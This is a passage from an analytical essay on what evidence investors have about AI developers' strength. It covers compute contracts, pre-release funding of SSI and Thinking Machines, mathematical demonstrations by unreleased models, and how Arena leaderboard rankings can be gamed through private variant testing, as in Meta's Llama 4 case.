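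On this view, Anthropic's more durable advantage is that large companies have made its programming tool, Claude Code, part of their procedures for building and checking software. Replacing it would mean changing those procedures as well as the model. More than 1,000 companies were paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier.

Rolfes offers the half-life as a judgement and shows no data for it. PitchBook sells data and research on private companies to investors, so it has a commercial reason to favour evidence that investors cannot get for free from a public leaderboard. Switching costs may also be lower than the note suggests. Peterson cites reporting that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract.

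The following months partly tested the idea. Mowshowitz says people disliked Opus 4.8 and the models released just before and after it, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, though more slowly, so existing customers can't have left in large numbers. Switching costs may protect a developer's existing sales without bringing in the new sales needed to justify its valuation.

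### Computing contracts

Anthropic announced large computing agreements along with its May round, for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and the use of SpaceX's data centres. A contract that a developer cannot cancel is close to a signal in the sense used here, because weak developers, which have less reason than strong ones to expect enough sales to pay for the capacity, should be afraid to sign. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of such obligations over about a decade and must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity.

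The signal is weaker than the contract totals suggest, because a developer that runs out of money stops paying and its suppliers bear part of the loss. A weak developer may therefore sign in the hope that its prospects improve. Some contracts are also easy to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $44 billion from July 2026, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's firm commitment is closer to $4 billion, plus the $3 billion to $5 billion that Rolfes estimates an emergency move would cost.

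Suppliers often invest in the developers that buy from them. In OpenAI's March round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Both sell computing to OpenAI, and together they account for about two thirds of the round. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that such deals inflate valuations, because the supplier gets its money back as sales and the next investors take the price it paid as their starting point.

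Suppose a chip company invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends $4 billion of it on the company's chips. If half of that $4 billion is profit, the stake has a net cost of $3 billion, and the chip company could rationally buy it even if it thought the stake was worth only $3.5 billion. But if it could have sold the same chips to someone else, the deal brings it no extra profit, and its investment is as informative as any other investor's. Grogan's argument also applies less well to rounds like Anthropic's in May, which investment firms led and in which large cloud companies supplied only $15 billion of the $65 billion raised.

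Amazon protected itself in another way, by making $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. It therefore needs less confidence in OpenAI at the start.

### Revenue as later evidence of a release

Defenders of releases reply that most of this revenue exists because customers could try a public model first. OpenAI's account of its business supports them, describing a "flywheel" in which more computing power produces more intelligent models, which lead to better products, faster adoption and more revenue. Gerstner likewise attributed Claude's adoption to its latest advances. Anthropic's $965 billion round came as it released Opus 4.8 and promised wide access to its unreleased Mythos model within weeks.

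If revenue follows from releases, an investor who counts both as separate evidence will be too confident. In the earlier example, a good reception raised the probability that a developer was strong from 50% to 75%. If the investor then learns that sales are good and treats this as a second, equally reliable test, the estimate rises to 90%. But if sales are good only because the reception was, the estimate should stay at 75%.

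Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a revenue figure can add little to what people already know. Mowshowitz's reading of prediction markets is that the disappointing sales figure lowered the company's expected value by only about 4%, because people already knew that its models had slipped. This is one observer's explanation of one price movement.

Revenue still adds information. Users can be enthusiastic in the first week without spending anything, while a company that pays $1 million and then renews has paid twice. Sales also depend on price, reliability and a developer's ability to serve large customers, all of which affect its future profits. So revenue gives delayed evidence about the model, along with new information about the business.

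### Developers funded before any release

Some developers have raised billions without a product to sell or a model that outsiders could test. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab.

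| Date | Developer | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SSI | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| By April 2025 | SSI | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | At least $10 billion |
| March 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed |
| July 2026 | SSI | Several billion dollars, from Nvidia | Undisclosed |

SSI's investors had little to judge it by except its people. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed their interest to Sutskever's reputation and the new approach he said his team was taking. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that even investors had seen only a limited amount of the research. Greenoaks nevertheless invested $500 million. Alphabet and Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's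 SSI, source says*. That article appeared in the same week that Alphabet's cloud business announced a deal to sell its AI chips to SSI.

Nvidia apparently saw more before it invested again in July 2026, since its announcement mentions "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026). Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past work, starting with AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth billions of dollars. The deal gives SSI ten times its previous computing power, much of it presumably on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has the mixed motives of any supplier that invests in a customer.

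Thinking Machines similarly had announced no product when it was seeking $2 billion, as The Decoder pointed out. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and its rival AMD took part, according to Parameter. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a further investment in the company and a plan to supply it with at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets customers adapt open-weight models that other companies developed, so it is weak evidence of whether Thinking Machines can build a leading model itself. FutureSearch (2026) found in mid-November 2026 that SSI, by contrast, had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months. An investor had predicted on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August, but none had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still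 have made nothing public by the end of 2028.

A founder's record is easier to check than a secret model, largely because the earlier work was public. Researchers could study AlexNet, and millions of people have used the GPT models, so outsiders know what Sutskever contributed to. His reputation at SSI therefore rests partly on those earlier releases. But he did much of that work with OpenAI's staff and computers, and it cannot show whether SSI's new approach works. People can also leave, as Gross did in 2025 when he quit as SSI's chief executive to join Meta.

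Newcomers can raise money on such thin evidence partly because their lower valuations require investors to believe much less. Suppose an investor wants 15% a year for ten years, and SSI will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing. At a valuation of $32 billion, the investment makes sense if the chance of success is at least about 13%, ignoring any shares that SSI sells later. An investor who wants the same return from Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion needs it to be worth $3.9 trillion on average, so even a guaranteed $1 trillion would fall well short.

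Measures that suit an established developer can therefore mislead an investor assessing a newcomer. In June 2026, Rolfes gave SSI 2.3 out of 10 and labelled it "distressed". SSI had no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia invested seven weeks later. It could treat SSI as a small chance of a very large success, and Sutskever's record made that chance plausible. Anthropic's investors needed reasons to expect a large business to keep growing for a decade, and the founders' records could provide few of those reasons.

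## The view that a release can be replaced, and what demonstrations prove

Nvidia saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before it invested, which suggests that a developer can persuade an investor without releasing anything. People who think a release can be replaced argue that an investor only needs to know whether the developer is likely enough to be strong to justify the price, not exactly how good its model is. Once the investor has enough evidence to judge that, they argue, more evidence will not change the decision.

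Suppose an investor thinks a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and will invest if the probability that it is strong reaches 70%. In the earlier example, a good public reception raised that probability to 75%. The developer could instead give a demonstration. In a demonstration, the developer shows what a model can do, or work the model has produced, and chooses the tasks or the conditions. If strong developers succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, a success raises the probability to about 73%, so the investor still invests.

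The developer avoids most of the drawbacks of release, including the risks of copying and public disappointment, and can give the demonstration months before the model is ready for customers. Reports by outside evaluators can serve the same purpose, and so can giving a few organisations access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. A demonstration is usually quicker to set up than either.

### Showing an idea without giving it away

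In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay for it afterwards. A developer that has found a cheaper way to train models faces this problem when an investor asks for evidence. If the developer explains the method, the investor may believe the claim but can also pass the method on. The risk is greater when the investor backs several developers, as Nvidia does with OpenAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. A confidentiality agreement helps, but it is hard to prove where a competitor got an idea.

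Showing a model's output avoids part of the problem, because an investor who watches a model repair a difficult piece of software learns that the training worked but not how the developer did it. Competitors who hear about it still learn that it can be done, and with enough outputs they can train their own models on them. The Shanghai researchers who improved an Alibaba model needed only about 5,000 of o1's answers.

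Sometimes a demonstration's output contains an idea that competitors can use. On November 5, 2026, an internal Claude model was working on the invariant subspace problem, a famous mathematical question, when it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. Nine days later it had a proof, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). OpenAI's demonstration had helped a competitor produce its own. Anthropic learned some mathematics from OpenAI's result, but it did not learn how OpenAI trains its models.

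*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models a firm that is racing its rivals to an innovation and needs outside money. Telling investors more gets the firm better terms but also improves its rivals' chances, because they hear whatever investors hear. In equilibrium the firm reveals only part of its knowledge, and investors can infer the rest because firms that know more reveal more.

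A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a developer can prove its strength by revealing only some of its techniques. A strong developer has ten unpublished techniques and a weak one has four. Each loses 0.5 for every technique it reveals, because rivals copy it, and gains 3 if it is thought strong. Revealing four techniques would not prove strength, because the weak developer could do the same and come out 1 ahead. If the strong developer reveals five, the weak one cannot match it. The strong developer then loses 2.5, comes out 0.5 ahead and keeps five techniques secret. If the loss were 0.7 per technique, revealing five would lose the strong developer 3.5, more than it would gain, so it would reveal nothing.

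This works only if investors can recognise a real technique, since a weak developer could otherwise pad its list. It also assumes that a developer can disclose part of its knowledge, which may be impossible if its whole advantage is one simple insight. It is easier to disclose only some of a model's outputs. For example, OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning with its mathematical results in October, and these reveal more about how the model works than a finished proof does.

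### What a cheaper channel has to catch

The low cost of a demonstration also makes it cheaper to attempt a false one. Suppose a channel costs 0.5 instead of the 2 that a release cost, with *G* = 6 and *F* = 0 as before. A false claim then fails to pay only if

*q* > (6 − 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.92,

compared with about 0.67 for the release. A strong developer that everyone believes nets 5.5 instead of 4. A weak one has less to lose by trying, so the cheaper channel must catch false claims more reliably.

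The demonstration in the first example catches a weak developer only 70% of the time. A false claim returns an average of 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.3, so weak developers will give demonstrations too. The investor can therefore learn from the result of a demonstration but not from a developer's willingness to give one. About 27% of successful demonstrations will still come from weak developers.

A second test would deter a weak developer from making a false claim. If the investor chooses two unrelated tasks, at a cost of 0.5 each, a weak developer passes both only 9% of the time, so its expected return is 0.09 × 6 − 1 = −0.46. A strong developer passes both 64% of the time, for an expected gain of 2.84. Its expected gain from a release would be 3.4 if the release cost 2, but only 0.4 if copying raised the cost to 5. Investor-chosen tests can therefore replace a release in this example, and they are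 the better choice for a developer that competitors can easily copy. Showing a rehearsed task twice would add much less evidence, because a weak developer that passes the first time will probably pass the second.

A penalty can also make up for a low cost. With *F* = 2.25, the required *q* falls back to two thirds. But a developer that fails in private loses little reputation, so the penalty would probably have to come from a contract or the law.

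### An edited video and a private showing

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person drew pictures, moved objects and talked, and Gemini appeared to reply at once by voice. Google had actually given the model still images from the footage and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent hand gestures, but it had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a written hint that this was a game. Google said in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention that the prompts were written rather than spoken.

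Journalists exposed the editing within days, helped by a Google blog post that gave the real prompts. Viewers could not have discovered the editing by trying Ultra, the best Gemini model, because Google did not release Ultra until February 2024. The video had some basis in fact, since the model could interpret the images. But viewers had no way to check how Google had made the video, so they were little better off than if Google had simply stated what the model could do.

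When OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft in 2022, the audience had more control. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and an adviser to the company, had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam without special training for it. In his 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, Gates recalls that the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and that an outside expert gave its exam the top grade. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he tested the model himself by having it translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English.

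Gates's exam was much better evidence than a video, although OpenAI had months to prepare for it. The company probably had less warning of Nadella's test. In January 2023, about two months before the public could use GPT-4, Microsoft announced an investment that press reports put at $10 billion. The private showing was not the only reason for the investment. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, its own researchers had tried GPT-4, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had shown how many people wanted such a product.

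### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

AI developers do not choose the questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Contestants get six new problems over two days, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs, according to Scientific American. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six. Each model scored 35 of 42 points (83%), enough for a gold medal. Grok 4, which anyone could use, scored 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Investors who had tested only Grok 4 would have badly underestimated what developers could do.

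OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark each proof independently and settled a score only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the Olympiad's coordinators, who marked them by the same standard as the students' proofs. Official marking is better evidence, because a developer may choose sympathetic graders, who may overlook gaps in a proof. The difference mattered less here because both companies published their proofs, so any good mathematician could mark them again.

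Neither group of graders could verify how the models had produced the answers. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said at the time that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped or whether the result could be repeated. Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that the company's model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google disclosed that it had given Gemini extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about Olympiad questions.

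The model in a demonstration may also be better than the one customers get. In August 2025, Google released a version of its Olympiad system, Gemini Deep Think, to subscribers. Google said this version was faster but reached only bronze-medal standard in the company's own tests on the same problems.

The venture firm Sequoia Capital interviewed OpenAI's team for *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* and highlighted that three researchers had needed only two months for the final push. This suggests that OpenAI can move quickly, which matters to anyone investing in its future models, although the three also relied on the company's wider infrastructure.

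### Proofs from unreleased models

By 2026, developers were showing solutions to mathematical problems that no human had solved. A proof suits a demonstration because it is hard to find but comparatively easy to check, and checking it doesn't require access to the model. If the proof is formal, a computer can do most of the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

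On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The quick correction is a point in favour of publishing proofs, but nobody can read 722 manuscripts in a day, so three withdrawals in the first day are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

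About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version might have problems. Even when there is code, someone has to check that it states the theorem the paper is about. In around 38 of 290 cases it did not state the main theorem at all, according to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper concerns an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but an investor who heard only that a computer had checked the results could easily have assumed that it did.

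Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem, published on December 2, presents a single result that was checked much more thoroughly. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's five-page proof settles the question by constructing a transformation with no such subspace.

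In January 2013, two experts, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof of the opposite answer to this problem, but a few days later it turned out to have a gap they could not close. This time outsiders could check the proof without relying on anyone's reputation or having access to Claude. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three separate checkers within four days of publication. The site also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem, which no machine had checked, according to Anthropic's own files. When the site removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed, Lean rejected the altered proof, as it should.

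*q* is therefore close to 1 for the claim that the theorem is true. Investors care about a different claim, that the developer is strong, and for that claim *q* is the chance that a weak developer would have failed to produce the same proof. A weak developer might succeed by trying a huge number of problems, spending far more on computing, or relying on human mathematicians.

It might also present someone else's proof as new without realising it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The model had found existing solutions in published papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a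 solution. The proofs could therefore be correct and still show only that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature.

### Failed attempts, computing and human help

The number of failed attempts can change what a set of successes shows about a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems, produced by an internal version of the company's next major model, Astra. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

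A model that solves one such problem in ten needs about 100 attempts to produce ten results, and a model that solves one in a thousand needs about 10,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computing. That figure apparently covers all ten together, though Willison read it as less than $2,000 for each. If failures cost as much as successes, 10,000 attempts would cost $2 million on the first reading and up to $20 million on the second. OpenAI had secured $122 billion in March, so it could have afforded either sum even if its model had been much weaker.

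In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results therefore imply a success rate of about 9%, though this counts partial progress as success and depends on which problems OpenAI picked. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that average covers only successes, and failed attempts took just as long, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each success.

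First Proof, a challenge by 11 mathematicians in February 2026, gives a less biased success rate because the developer chose neither the problems nor how many to report. The mathematicians set ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026) and believed that at least five of its attempts were right (The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, 2026). Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. If exactly five attempts were right, the model's underlying success rate on similar problems could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%. A shared set of problems also lets investors compare developers, which they cannot do when each company picks its own. The Washington Post has since reported on a second round.

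Human help is harder to measure, because outsiders cannot tell from a finished proof how much of the work the model did. OpenAI said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that a person had edited one write-up for readability (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). For the earlier ten results, people prepared the manuscripts with the model. Anthropic's staff confirmed Claude's invariant subspace proof and worked with Claude on the wording. In an earlier Anthropic project that found weaknesses in cryptography, Willison reports, the prompts included a reminder that the company was "not looking for low hanging fruit", and the computing cost $100,000. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

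| | OpenAI's ten results, summer 2026 | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Anthropic's invariant subspace proof, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | No figure | About 4,000 | No figure reported |
| Computing | Roughly $2,000, in total or for each problem | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result | No figure reported, but at least nine days passed |
| Human help | People prepared the manuscripts with the model | Nearly always one prompt, with one write-up edited by a person | Staff confirmed the proof and helped with the wording |
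| Ability at paid work | Not tested by a proof | Not tested by a proof | Not tested by a proof |

OpenAI's fuller disclosure in October followed pressure from mathematicians. A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked developers to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It also asked them to stop testing private models on hard problems, because it feared that AI companies would get far ahead of everyone else in the field. A developer that agreed could not give this kind of demonstration until it released the model.

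A 9% success rate can be very useful in mathematics, where people can discard the failures, especially if a computer identifies them. It would be useless to a bank that wanted a model to process loan applications, because staff would have to check every one and redo most of them. The bank would learn more from a month's trial on old applications than from all 722 manuscripts. An investor betting on AI that speeds up AI research has better reason to care about the proofs, since rare successes are also valuable in research. But checking whether a new training method works usually takes an expensive experiment, while Lean can check a proof cheaply.

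OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), about five weeks after it announced the ten results of its summer demonstration. The internal version may have been better than the one on sale, as with Gemini Deep Think. But OpenAI knew in the summer that customers could soon compare its claims with the product, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate. When it published the October manuscripts, it gave no release date for the model behind them and said only that it was working to release the model responsibly.

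## Whether leaderboard positions measure capability

Anyone can test a released model, but comparing it fairly with its rivals takes time and expertise that many investors lack. Leaderboards offer a shortcut by publicly ranking models by test scores or users' votes. The best-known one based on votes is Arena, whose rankings settled the bets on GPT-5 described earlier. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of consumers, investors and technology companies treating Arena's rankings as credible evidence of quality.

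### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Because the names are hidden, a famous developer gets no advantage from its reputation.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It gives each model one rating and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. If model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, the predicted chance that A wins is

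*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. With a ten-point lead, it should win only 51.4%.

The leading models have similar ratings. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues noted that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. Under the rating formula, that win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place, so a small error in a rating can move a model several places.

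Such errors are common because each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of the error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Even after 3,000 votes, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way, or four places at the spacing above.

A single rating also predicts some comparisons poorly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. If that factor applies to the log-odds, a new version rated 50 points above the old one wins about 60% of their contests instead of the predicted 57%. Investors who judge a developer's progress by the change in its rating may therefore slightly underestimate it. Correcting for this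 effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard.

### Private testing and the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combines data on about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed that they had submitted models themselves.

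Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. To find out how many did so, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they counted ten private variants from Google, seven from Amazon, and 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong, and some identifications rest on only one or two answers.

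A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If ten variants are equally good, their measured ratings differ only by random error. Each has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true rating, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The highest score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

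With 3,000 votes for each variant, this comes to about ten points. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in the summary of their findings, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the revised text of their paper. Error in the votes cannot produce gains of either size. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the variants would have to differ greatly in quality.

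The table below shows the average gain from publishing the best of several variants. In the last column, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from Singh and colleagues.

| Variants tested | Equally good, 3,000 votes each | Equally good, 1,000 votes each | Truly different, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points | 12 points |
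| 10 | 10 points | 17 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points | 47 points |

When ten variants truly differ, about 29 of the 32 points gained in the last column reflect a better model and three reflect luck. Customers who get the selected variant therefore get a model that voters prefer. The comparison with other developers is still unfair if they tested only one variant, but an investor may reasonably count the ability to produce ten good candidates as a strength.

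Singh and colleagues also ran two small experiments on Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but two versions of one model are too few to show how much developers usually gain from submitting several versions.

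### Training for Arena's questions

Developers that test more models on Arena also see more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much this data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena, with another AI model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its matchups against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained on 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy trained on 70% won 49.9%. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU barely changed, falling from 66.5% to 65.9% in the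 copy with the most Arena data.

Training a small model on Arena's questions improved its results on similar questions but not its MMLU score. The researchers took this as evidence that such training raises a model's ranking without making it better in general. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it could easily miss an improvement in writing clear answers, and the experiment involved only one model, which had a lot of room to improve. The experiment does show that a developer can more than double a model's success on questions like Arena's without teaching it more facts.

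### Arena's answer to the criticism

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of these findings. Its strongest objection was that the simulation behind the 100-point gain drew scores from a distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, so the result had nothing to do with actual votes. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. That estimate is close to the 14 points in the table for equally good variants. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

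LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it also means that the four-place gap between the copies is not meaningful. Arena's public ranking makes such gaps look meaningful. According to Hays and colleagues, it did not allow ties in March 2026, even between models whose margins overlapped.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's systems could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

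Singh and colleagues also disagreed with LMArena about how well Arena represented open models. LMArena put these models' share at 40.9% and said the researchers had reported 8.8% because they left out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' revised paper lists open-weight models at 29.7% and fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, at 8.9%. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure, so most of the disagreement was over definitions.

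LMArena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with no human voters. Singh and colleagues replied in effect by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But the models behind that correlation were not all trained to do well on ArenaHard, and it could weaken once developers train models for the test. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn Arena's style of question, but it does not show how many places a leading developer would gain.

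In *good leaderboards gamed*, Reiter (2025) accepted much of the criticism but still considered Arena one of the best leaderboards because it measures things people care about. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) later found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that deliberate manipulation could move models many places in vote-based rankings, even when the organisers act in good faith.

### Llama 4 Maverick

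Meta gained far more from its treatment of Llama 4 Maverick than it could have from luck. Its April 2025 announcement of the open-weight model's release reported an Arena rating of 1,417. That was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a developer, evidently Meta, that tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place.

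Testers soon noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one people could download. Meta had adapted the Arena version, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation. The name was accurate, and Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, but readers could easily assume that the rating belonged to the released model. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

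Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters had preferred. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said Meta should have made clearer that the model it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to change its rules and to test the version Meta had released, which later came 32nd.

Meta's released model ranked 30 places below its experimental one. That gap is too large to blame on random error, since publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 13 points. The experimental model earned its score from real people who preferred its answers, but attaching that score to the released model gave a false impression. By contrast, when Epoch AI repeated the science test on the released model, it got roughly the score Meta had reported.

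Outsiders discovered the substitution within days because they could download the weights and compare the answers. If Meta had kept the model private and shown investors only its Arena rating, the investors could not have made that comparison.

### What Arena requires of developers now

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, closes the loophole that Meta used. A model qualifies for the public leaderboard if anyone can download its weights, use it through an API with published prices, or reach it through a widely available service. To get a ranking before a model qualifies, its developer must let visitors chat with it on Arena, publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score's appearance, and confirm in writing that the released model will be the same one. If the developer misses the deadline or releases something different,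 Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

To hold a public Arena rank, the developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. This makes it expensive to win a high rank with a model that uses far more computing power than the developer can afford to offer customers. A developer could do so for a month, but could not use the rank in place of a release for long.

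Developers can still test unreleased models anonymously, in as many variants as Arena has room for. Each test continues until the model has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model. Developers cannot withdraw a public model from testing, and Arena will publish its score whatever it is.

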